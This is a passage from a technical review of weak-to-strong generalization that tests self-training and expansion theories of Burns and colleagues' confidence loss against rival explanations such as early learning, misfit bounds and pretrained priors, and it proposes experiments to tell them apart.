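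The argument about margins also implies that limits on the weights should help, because confidence produces consistency if something keeps the student's output from becoming steeper. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), averaging the weights over the course of training, and LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to a small set of changes in each layer. None clearly improved on plain fine-tuning. The prediction, though, is about combining such limits with the confidence loss, and Burns and colleagues describe these methods only as alternatives to it.

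The central prediction of the neighborhood theorems has little support from language models so far. None of these experiments produced a gain like the one Wei and colleagues got from a consistency penalty on MNIST-M images.

### Copied mistakes and early stopping

Students trained with the confidence loss agree less with their supervisors, mainly on the supervisors' mistakes, as a theory of correction predicts. Agreement rates can also show the minimum number of mistakes a student copied, because agreement equals the supervisor's accuracy, minus the student's new mistakes, plus the mistakes it copied. Burns and colleagues report that students trained with plain fine-tuning had consistently high agreement with their supervisors, often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 75, the student must have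 copied at least 15 mistakes.

In a few of the cases where the confidence loss worked best, the student's agreement with its supervisor was lower than its accuracy. Both measures count the questions that student and supervisor both get right. Agreement also counts the supervisor's mistakes that the student copied, while accuracy also counts the ones it corrected. These students therefore corrected more than half of their supervisors' mistakes.

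Students that copy weak labels less aren't necessarily more accurate. Burns and colleagues also added random noise to the weak labels, which made students worse at reproducing them, especially early in training, but did not improve the students' final performance. The confidence loss must therefore do something more specific than interfere with imitation.

Among other things, the confidence loss preserves early corrections. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, accuracy under plain fine-tuning often began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. When the gap was small, accuracy usually kept rising. The early decline must come from the student learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes that carries over to new examples, because a student in its first pass hasn't seen any example twice and so can't yet be memorizing individual labels.

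The size of the early-stopping benefit suggests that preservation is not the whole explanation. Plain fine-tuning has a headline PGR of 25%, and ideal early stopping adds 15 points, which brings it to about 40%. The confidence loss reached nearly 80%. On this rough estimate, avoiding the late decline accounts for about 15 of the 55 points between the two methods, and the other 40 require corrections that plain fine-tuning did not achieve at any single stopping point.

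The estimate could be well off, because the 15 points summarize many pairs of models and the 25% comes from one extreme pair. The model may also get different examples right at different points in training. The loss can preserve one correct answer while training continues to improve others, which stopping at a single point cannot do. Still, the shortfall is 40 points, and a considerable part of it could come from correct answers spreading between examples, as self-training theory requires.

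### Mistakes that are easy to imitate

The theory's most specific prediction is that a strong model can correct scattered mistakes but not clustered ones, even at the same error rate. Burns and colleagues tested something close to this by simulating supervisors that make different kinds of mistakes.

In their simplest experiment, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a mid-sized model's representation of SciQ. Each supervisor used only the first k numbers in the representation, while the student used all of them, so the student could copy any supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labeled another 13,000, rounding each label to 0 or 1. Burns and colleagues then replaced these labels with true ones, flipping enough at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. A third set combined both kinds of mistakes by adding random flips to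 the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers.

| Supervisor's mistakes | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Student can copy them exactly | No substantial improvement over the supervisor |
| Random flips, same accuracy | Much more accurate than its labels |
| 300-number supervisor plus random flips | About as accurate as that supervisor without the flips |

All three results fit the theory. Lang and colleagues' expansion condition fails in the first row, because the student can match the weak labels exactly. Random flips are the opposite case, and the ideal one. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, a group of 21 neighbors has a mislabeled majority only about 2.6% of the time. In the mixed case, the student removed the scattered mistakes and kept the systematic ones. But the experiment did not use the confidence loss, so it supports the theory's account of labels and neighbors, not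 its account of self-labels.

Further experiments on fine-tuned language models kept the supervisor's error rate the same but changed which labels were wrong. The errors were placed on random examples, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the examples where a student trained on true labels was least confident, or the examples where it was most confidently correct. Results varied widely depending on where the errors were. With random errors, students often improved throughout training. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors.

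Mistakes that are easy to imitate are nearly the same as mistakes whose neighbors are also mislabeled, if neighbors are examples the student treats as similar. A mistake is easy to imitate if learning it on some examples helps the student reproduce it on others. This happens when the mislabeled examples are more similar to one another than to correctly labeled ones, as measured by the student's inner product Kᵢⱼ. Long prompts on unrelated subjects can be close together in this sense because length is a feature the student can use.

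If we define neighbors by meaning, the weak labels can become easier to copy without any change in how well a question's neighbors are labeled. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt with the supervisor's verdict on the answer and a request for the model's opinion. The questions, the weak labels and the supervisor's accuracy stayed the same, so questions with similar meanings were labeled as well or as badly as before, but the student could now copy every label by reading one word.

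| Average PGR across tasks | Original prompts | Prompts with the supervisor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Correction almost disappeared. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but it recovered less than 5% of the gap on average. This is confirmation as the theory describes it, because a student that learns during the warm-up to repeat the verdict produces self-labels that match the weak labels, and the loss then reinforces the copying.

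The collapse is also strong evidence about which kind of neighborhood matters. A theorem based only on the meaning of the questions gives no reason to expect it. The version by Lang and colleagues does predict it, because a student that reads the verdict copies the supervisor exactly, and c_L is zero over any class containing that student.

Real supervisors' mistakes fall somewhere between random and fully predictable. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, pairs of the five supervisors gave the same answer on about 75% of the SciQ test questions. The supervisors were wrong 29% of the time on average, so they would have agreed on about 59% if their mistakes were independent. The higher agreement means that when one supervisor was wrong, another was also wrong about 57% of the time, twice the rate expected from independent mistakes. The supervisors came from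 different developers, so many of the mistakes probably reflect something about the questions. A student could learn to repeat those mistakes, but a large student may also have knowledge that the small models lacked.

Learning from all five supervisors should scatter some of the remaining mistakes. A student trained on a weighted average of the losses for the five sets of labels reached 83.2% without the confidence loss and 85.3% with it, compared with 83.2% and 84.3% for the best students with a single supervisor. This gives little support to the idea that scattering mistakes helps, although adding supervisors can do little about mistakes that most of them share.

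### Variants of the loss

Besides entropy, Burns and colleagues tried the penalty −(p − 0.5)², which is lowest at 0 and 1. If all the terms have similar weights, the analysis of a single example predicts that both penalties should do worse than self-labels, as they generally did in full fine-tuning. The squared penalty pushes the logit with a force of

2(p − 0.5) · p(1 − p),

which never exceeds 0.10, compared with up to 0.22 for entropy and 0.50 for a self-label. With a weak label of 0.1, its critical weight is 0.87, higher even than the 0.76 for entropy.

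However, an experimenter can compensate for a weak force by choosing a larger weight. The prediction also concerns the shape of each penalty and would hold whether or not examples had useful neighbors.

The theorems on entropy minimization best fit the earlier finding that both penalties helped linear classifiers on frozen models. The match is imperfect because the theorems limit the norm of the classifier's weights, while Burns and colleagues generally trained their linear classifiers without weight decay. In their experiments, only the training time limited how large the weights grew.

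The remaining ingredient, class balance, mattered for the confidence loss in only a few cases, but the entropy and squared penalties gave negative results without it or when one class was much more common than the other.

Balancing would be decisive only occasionally, as an example shows. Suppose half of the weak labels are 0.9, half are 0.1, and λ is 0.75. If the student has started answering "positive" every time and the threshold is fixed at 0.5, all self-labels are 1. The predictions settle at 0.975 and 0.775, and the student never recovers. With a balanced threshold, the examples at 0.775 fall in the lower half and receive a self-label of 0. Their target drops to 0.025, and the student starts to separate the classes again. If the student had separated the classes from the start, both thresholds would have given the same self-labels.

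Wei and colleagues' label-free theorem sets a minimum frequency for each class, which guards against the same collapse, so the theory passes this test. But the test is easy, because any method that rewards confidence without checking it against true labels needs such a safeguard.

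## Could something else explain the gains?

Theories besides self-training also predict that a student can beat its supervisor. They attribute the gain to the order in which networks learn, the student's certainty, its distance from the supervisor, its pretrained knowledge or the makeup of the data. Most explain why plain fine-tuning works at all, and only some extend to the confidence loss. Worked examples without a named source are original calculations.

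### Regular patterns before mistakes

The formula for the confidence loss is older than weak-to-strong research. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, trained image models on partly wrong labels. The target in their "hard bootstrapping" loss is a weighted average of the given label and the network's current most probable class. Burns and colleagues use the same kind of target, with soft weak labels, a warm-up and a balanced threshold.

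Reed and colleagues justify the bootstrapping loss with an argument about similar inputs. Suppose a photograph shows two cars and the annotator marked only one. To fit these labels, a network has to learn to tell the two cars apart, when a car detector should learn to treat them alike. Mixing the network's own prediction into the target reduces the pressure to learn this distinction. So noise-robust training and expansion theory share an intuition, though the bootstrapping loss doesn't compare inputs either.

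Noise-robust training is a separate explanation because it emphasizes when a model fits different examples. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) shows that image networks fit correctly labeled examples before mislabeled ones, even when most labels are random.

A small model shows why. It is trained on 1,000 similar questions whose answer is "yes", 800 of them labeled correctly. One shared weight affects all 1,000 predictions, and each question also has its own weight. When every prediction is 0.5, each label contributes a gradient of size 0.5 to the shared weight and to its question's own weight. The 200 wrong labels cancel part of the shared weight's gradient, leaving 300 in the right direction, so the shared weight initially changes 600 times as fast as each question's own weight.

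Later in training, the wrong labels affect the weight updates more than the correct ones do. The model has almost fitted the correctly labeled questions, so their gradients are small, while the wrong labels produce large gradients on their private weights. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) describes the remedy as keeping the gradients of correct labels large and preventing those of wrong labels from dominating.

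Self-labels weaken the pull toward weak labels that the student confidently disagrees with. If the student's probability is 0.9 and the weak label is 0.1, giving a self-label of 1 a weight of λ = 0.75 cuts the pull toward the wrong label from 0.8 to 0.125. The confidence loss then works like early stopping applied to each example separately.

The results from image classification look discouraging at first. Arazo and colleagues tested hard bootstrapping with a fixed self-weight of 0.2 on CIFAR-10 photographs with random label noise:

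| Noise level | Plain training, best → final accuracy | Self-weight 0.2, best → final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.7% → 81.8% | 89.7% → 81.4% |
| 50% | 84.8% → 55.9% | 84.8% → 56.4% |
| 80% | 67.8% → 25.3% | 68.0% → 25.7% |

The self-labels prevented almost none of the decline. But the table is weak evidence against Burns and colleagues' version, because a self-weight of 0.2 is too low for any disagreement with a hard label to be stable. They used 0.75 for their largest students, which is high enough.

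Arazo and colleagues got better results by choosing a separate weight for each example. They estimated the probability that a label was wrong from how badly the network fit it, and used that probability as the self-weight. At high noise levels they also needed a penalty, much like the balanced threshold, to stop the network from assigning every example to one class.

A related method builds its targets from a running average of the network's predictions. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) reports that under ordinary cross-entropy these targets eventually overfit the wrong labels too, unless the loss includes another term that keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones.

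If the early-learning account is right, the self-labels have to take over before the student learns the supervisor's mistakes. Introducing them only after a full pass through the data should then remove most of the gain. The expansion theorems concern only the finished student, so timing plays no role in them.

The account has two weaknesses. First, preserving early predictions can't produce a correct answer that the student never had, and the late decline seems to explain only about 15 of the 55 points in the headline comparison. Second, a weak supervisor's mistakes aren't random. If they follow a simple pattern, such as occurring on long prompts, the student may learn them early too.

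### Certain students and reversed losses

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, which appeared at a 2026 conference, connects the gain to the student's entropy. Its main inequality uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(p‖w) = p log(p/w) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − w)).

With p the student's prediction and w the supervisor's, and with losses averaged over inputs and training runs,

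student's loss ≤ supervisor's loss − KL(p‖w) + residual.

Here "loss" is cross-entropy against the true labels. The divergence equals a reverse cross-entropy, −p log w − (1 − p) log(1 − w), minus the student's entropy H(p), so the bound contains +H(p). The paper concludes that lower entropy favors weak-to-strong gains and cites the confidence loss as a method that encourages lower entropy.

That conclusion needs care, because the reverse cross-entropy changes with p as well. For a weak label of 0.1:

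| Student's prediction p | Entropy H(p) | Improvement credited, KL(p‖w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0.975 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

The students at 0.025 and 0.975 are equally certain, but the bound gives about 50 times as much improvement for the one that disagrees with the supervisor as for the one that agrees. It even gives more improvement for the undecided student than for the certain one that agrees. The bound depends on the student's distance from the supervisor, and entropy is only one component of that distance.

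The credit is also provisional because the residual may cancel it. The residual is the product of the student's distance from the truth and its distance from what the paper calls the posterior mean teacher. That teacher is the average of all the supervisors that could have led to the same student, such as supervisors trained on different samples. A student that matches this average has a residual of zero and improves on its supervisor by removing the supervisor's random variation, but it keeps the mistakes that every retrained supervisor would make.

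The analysis improves on earlier work by not assuming that the student can represent the truth. However, the paper's only proof that the residual vanishes is for an example with squared error, where a very wide student learns from a random linear supervisor. If the number of weak labels is a fraction γ of the number of input dimensions, the gain approaches B(1 − γ), where B is the supervisor's variance. In that limit, the average supervisor's predictions contain almost no signal, so the student improves on the supervisor by reproducing only a fraction γ of the noise. The gain also shrinks toward this value as the student grows, whereas larger students gained more in the language experiments of Burns and colleagues.

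The inequality holds for any student, including one trained on self-labels. But the paper doesn't show that self-labels keep the residual small, and without that the entropy result doesn't explain the confidence loss.

Both this paper and Yao and colleagues recommend a different change, which is to swap the student and the supervisor in the training loss. With reverse cross-entropy, the weak label pushes the logit with a force of

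p(1 − p) log(w/(1 − w)).

This force is almost zero when the student is certain. For a student at 0.99 and a weak label of 0.1, it is 0.02, compared with 0.89 for ordinary cross-entropy. Even without self-labels, reverse losses therefore protect the student's confident disagreements with the supervisor. The protection is temporary, because the loss is still smallest when the student gives the supervisor's answer. With much longer training, the gains from a reverse loss should fade, while disagreements maintained by self-labels should last.

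Yao and colleagues prove that the inequality holds with no residual if the student minimizes the reverse KL divergence and the set of possible students is convex and contains the true labeling. Convex means that averaging the predictions of any two possible students gives another possible student. They intend this for a student in which only the final layer is trained. The theorem covers changing the loss, but not training the student on its own labels.

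In their experiments, reverse KL beat ordinary KL in all 12 comparisons with GPT-2 models. Replacing ordinary cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy in the confidence loss also improved it, so the reverse losses and the confidence loss don't seem to be complete substitutes for each other.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* compared the losses on two sets of chatbot preferences, with six pairs of GPT-2 or Qwen models each:

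| Average change in accuracy from plain cross-entropy | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | −0.1 points | +0.6 points |
| Reverse cross-entropy | −0.3 | +0.7 |

The two losses helped in the same seven cases and hurt in the same five. That could mean they have a common effect, but an unusually good or bad run of the plain baseline would also shift both losses' differences from it in the same direction.

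A third loss, which uses no self-labels and applies reverse cross-entropy only where the supervisor is unsure, beat the confidence loss in 11 of the 12 cases. This comparison used preference data, but Burns and colleagues got their large gains on other tasks, so it doesn't show that self-labels are unnecessary on those tasks.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

The subtracted term KL(p‖w) comes from misfit theories, in which the student improves by at least as much as it disagrees with its supervisor. Moses Charikar and colleagues proved this for squared error in 2024. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended it to classification.

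The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Picture the possible students as a convex region that contains the truth, with the supervisor outside it. Training finds the student closest to the supervisor. The lines from that student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, so

distance²(truth, supervisor) ≥ distance²(truth, student) + distance²(student, supervisor).

For classification, KL divergence replaces squared distance. If the supervisor's loss is 0.60 and the remaining misfit is 0.10, the student's loss is at most 0.50.

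Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that even a linear layer followed by the usual conversion to probabilities doesn't satisfy the convexity requirement, because the average of two such classifiers is generally not another one. They instead train a weighted average of k classifiers, with an error term that shrinks like 1/√k.

With k = 100 and GPT-2 models on four language datasets, larger students had more misfit and lower test loss. But the misfit consistently exceeded the improvement, contrary to the inequality. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the discrepancy to the assumption that some student is exactly right, because the two quantities were closer when they measured the losses against the best strong model. The result is also about loss, and they note that it doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

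In expansion theory, the error bounds of Wei and Lang rise with the share of weak labels that the student contradicts, while the bound in misfit theory falls. The bounds differ because the theories make different assumptions about how the student is chosen. In misfit theory, the student already fits the weak labels as closely as any model in its class can, so even the correct model would disagree with them at least as much.

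Self-labels break this selection by pulling the student away from the closest fit, so the extra disagreement is no longer guaranteed to help. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 200 of 1,000 questions and two students each contradict 100 of its labels. A student whose contradictions are all corrections makes 100 mistakes, while one whose contradictions are all new mistakes makes 300.

One could try to apply the inequality by treating the mixed target, the weak label plus the self-label, as the supervisor. The inequality would then show that the student improves on the mixed target, but it would leave open the original question of whether the mixed target is better than the weak label.

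Disagreement also wasn't enough in the experiment with noisy weak labels, where students copied less but didn't end up more accurate. Misfit may help predict how large the gain from plain training will be, but it doesn't identify what makes students trained with the confidence loss disagree with the weak labels where those labels are wrong.

### Knowledge from pretraining

Perhaps the student can already do the task, and the confidence loss only stops the weak labels from damaging that ability. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. It models the pretrained student as a mixture of "concepts", such as different ways of answering a question. The supervisor demonstrates the right concept but executes it badly. In the paper's running example, the supervisor is a small model that answers like a pirate,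 as intended, but gets the facts wrong.

Fine-tuning on such answers produces a compromise between the supervisor and the pretrained student. Somerstep and colleagues prove in a linear model that if both are biased, the compromise is also biased, no matter how much data there is. If each has a squared error of E and they get equal weight, the compromise has a squared error of at least E/2. In this picture, the confidence loss gives more weight to the pretrained student.

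They couldn't train GPT-4o-mini with a custom loss, so they approximated the confidence loss by giving every training question two answers, one from the weak model and one from the strong model itself. They compared this with their own method, in which the strong model sees several weak answers in its prompt, writes new answers to other questions and then trains on those. GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 10. The figures are averages over four weak models:

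| Method | TruthfulQA, content | TruthfulQA, pirate style | AlpacaEval, content | AlpacaEval, pirate style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers per question | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Rewritten answers | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |

The approximation kept the content accurate but lost much of the style, as the theory predicts for a student held close to its starting point. However, it is a poor substitute for the real loss because the strong model's answers were generated before any training, so none were in pirate style. With the actual confidence loss, the warm-up comes first, so the self-labels would already reflect the new style.

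The success of the rewritten answers is more informative because it suggests that weak examples can identify the task while the strong model supplies most of the knowledge. This fits how Burns and colleagues describe their results. It would also explain why large students, which contain more knowledge, gain most from self-labels.

However, pretrained knowledge isn't enough on its own. Students that saw the supervisor's verdict in their prompts had the same knowledge but corrected almost none of the supervisor's errors. The weak labels fitted the concept "repeat the verdict" better than "judge the answer". Protecting a student's prior is therefore only worthwhile once the student has learned the right task from the weak labels.

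The pretrained-prior account and expansion theory differ on which wrong weak labels get corrected. On the prior account, a wrong label gets corrected if the pretrained model already tends toward the right answer to that question. Under expansion theory, correction should also depend on the labels of similar questions, so it could differ between two questions the model knows equally well.

### Groups that are rare in the data

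*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers misleading features, such as the water in the background of most pictures of water birds. Water birds on land are then a minority group, whose share may differ between the data that trained the supervisor and the data it labels for the student.

In this theory, both models can represent the truth, but the student's representation separates the bird from the background more cleanly, so the student learns with less random error. If the minority shares are equal and there are enough weak labels, the student always improves on its supervisor. When the two models represent the groups very differently, a difference between the minority shares reduces the gain in proportion to the square of that difference.

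A case from the paper shows how the gain can vanish. Let the minority share be 40% for the supervisor and 10% for the student, and test on balanced data. Let m be the number of dimensions the supervisor uses for the bird and background together, relative to the bird alone, and s the squared distance between the groups in units of their variance. Apart from a common factor, the student saves m − 1 in random error and loses

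(0.3² − 0.1²) · s = 0.08s

to the misleading feature. It does worse than the supervisor once s exceeds 12.5(m − 1), however many weak labels it gets.

Liu and colleagues found the predicted pattern on four image datasets, using frozen models and training only the final layer. When the supervisor had been trained on skewed data, the average gain was positive if the student's data were equally skewed, and the gain fell as the student's data became more balanced.

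Their remedy is to retrain the student on the examples about which it is most confident. The targets are still the weak labels, but the loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the student's probability for the weak label and q is between 0 and 1. This loss reduces the influence of labels to which the student assigns low probability. At q = 1, a label with a probability of 10% produces a gradient of size 0.09 on its logit, compared with 0.9 under cross-entropy.

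Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on a face dataset to 11.7% on ImageNet-9, and accuracy on the worst group of the bird dataset rose by 21.1%. When the supervisor's data were skewed and the student's balanced, most of the gain came from choosing confident examples. Training on all examples instead lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while returning to plain cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0.

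Liu and colleagues explain part of this benefit by showing that the confident subset contains fewer minority examples, which brings the student's data closer to the supervisor's. Selecting examples by confidence can therefore raise accuracy without correcting any labels. This explanation doesn't directly apply to the confidence loss, which keeps every example and gives each weak label the same weight. Burns and colleagues also divided each training set between supervisor and student, which should have left little mismatch between their data.

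### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Existing experiments usually change several things at once. A student trained with the confidence loss is more certain, disagrees more and has more accurate predictions to protect, so its higher accuracy fits nearly every account. Four interventions would give more distinctive results:

| Intervention | Expansion | Early learning | Low entropy | Pretrained prior |
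|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make neighbors' answers more consistent, keep entropy fixed | More correction | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Freeze self-labels after the warm-up | Lose the gain from later spreading | Keep most of the gain | Keep the gain if entropy stays low | Keep most of the gain |
| Start self-labels after one full pass | No direct prediction | Lose most of the gain | Keep the gain if final entropy is the same | Lose what the weak labels have overwritten |
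| Cluster the wrong labels, keep their number fixed | Less correction | Less correction if clusters are learned early | Little change | Little change if the student knows the answers |

The fixed-entropy experiment is the most direct test of the theory. Researchers would choose neighbors in the pretrained model, before weak labels could affect its representation, and check on a labeled sample that neighbors usually share an answer. They would then train several students with the same λ but progressively larger rewards for consistency between neighbors. A separate entropy term would keep average certainty equal across the students throughout training. Matching certainty afterward by rescaling the logits would be pointless, because rescaling doesn't change any answers.

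To test whether the gains depend on updating the self-labels during training, a copy of the student saved at the end of the warm-up could label the whole training set. A new student could then start from the same checkpoint and train on these fixed labels mixed with the weak ones. If it did as well as a student whose self-labels kept changing, there would be little reason to attribute the gains to repeated rounds of correction. Prompting the pretrained model for self-labels, without using any weak labels, would show how much of the gain was available before training began.

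Clustering the wrong labels can separate the effect of the pretrained prior from those of expansion and early learning. It can't easily separate the last two from each other, because a cluster of mistakes is also a pattern that a network learns quickly. To hold the prior constant, researchers would select mislabeled questions on which the pretrained model gives the right answer the same probability, say 60%, and vary only the weak labels of their neighbors. They would also need to report results for each question, because the average PGR can stay the same while the student corrects different mistakes.
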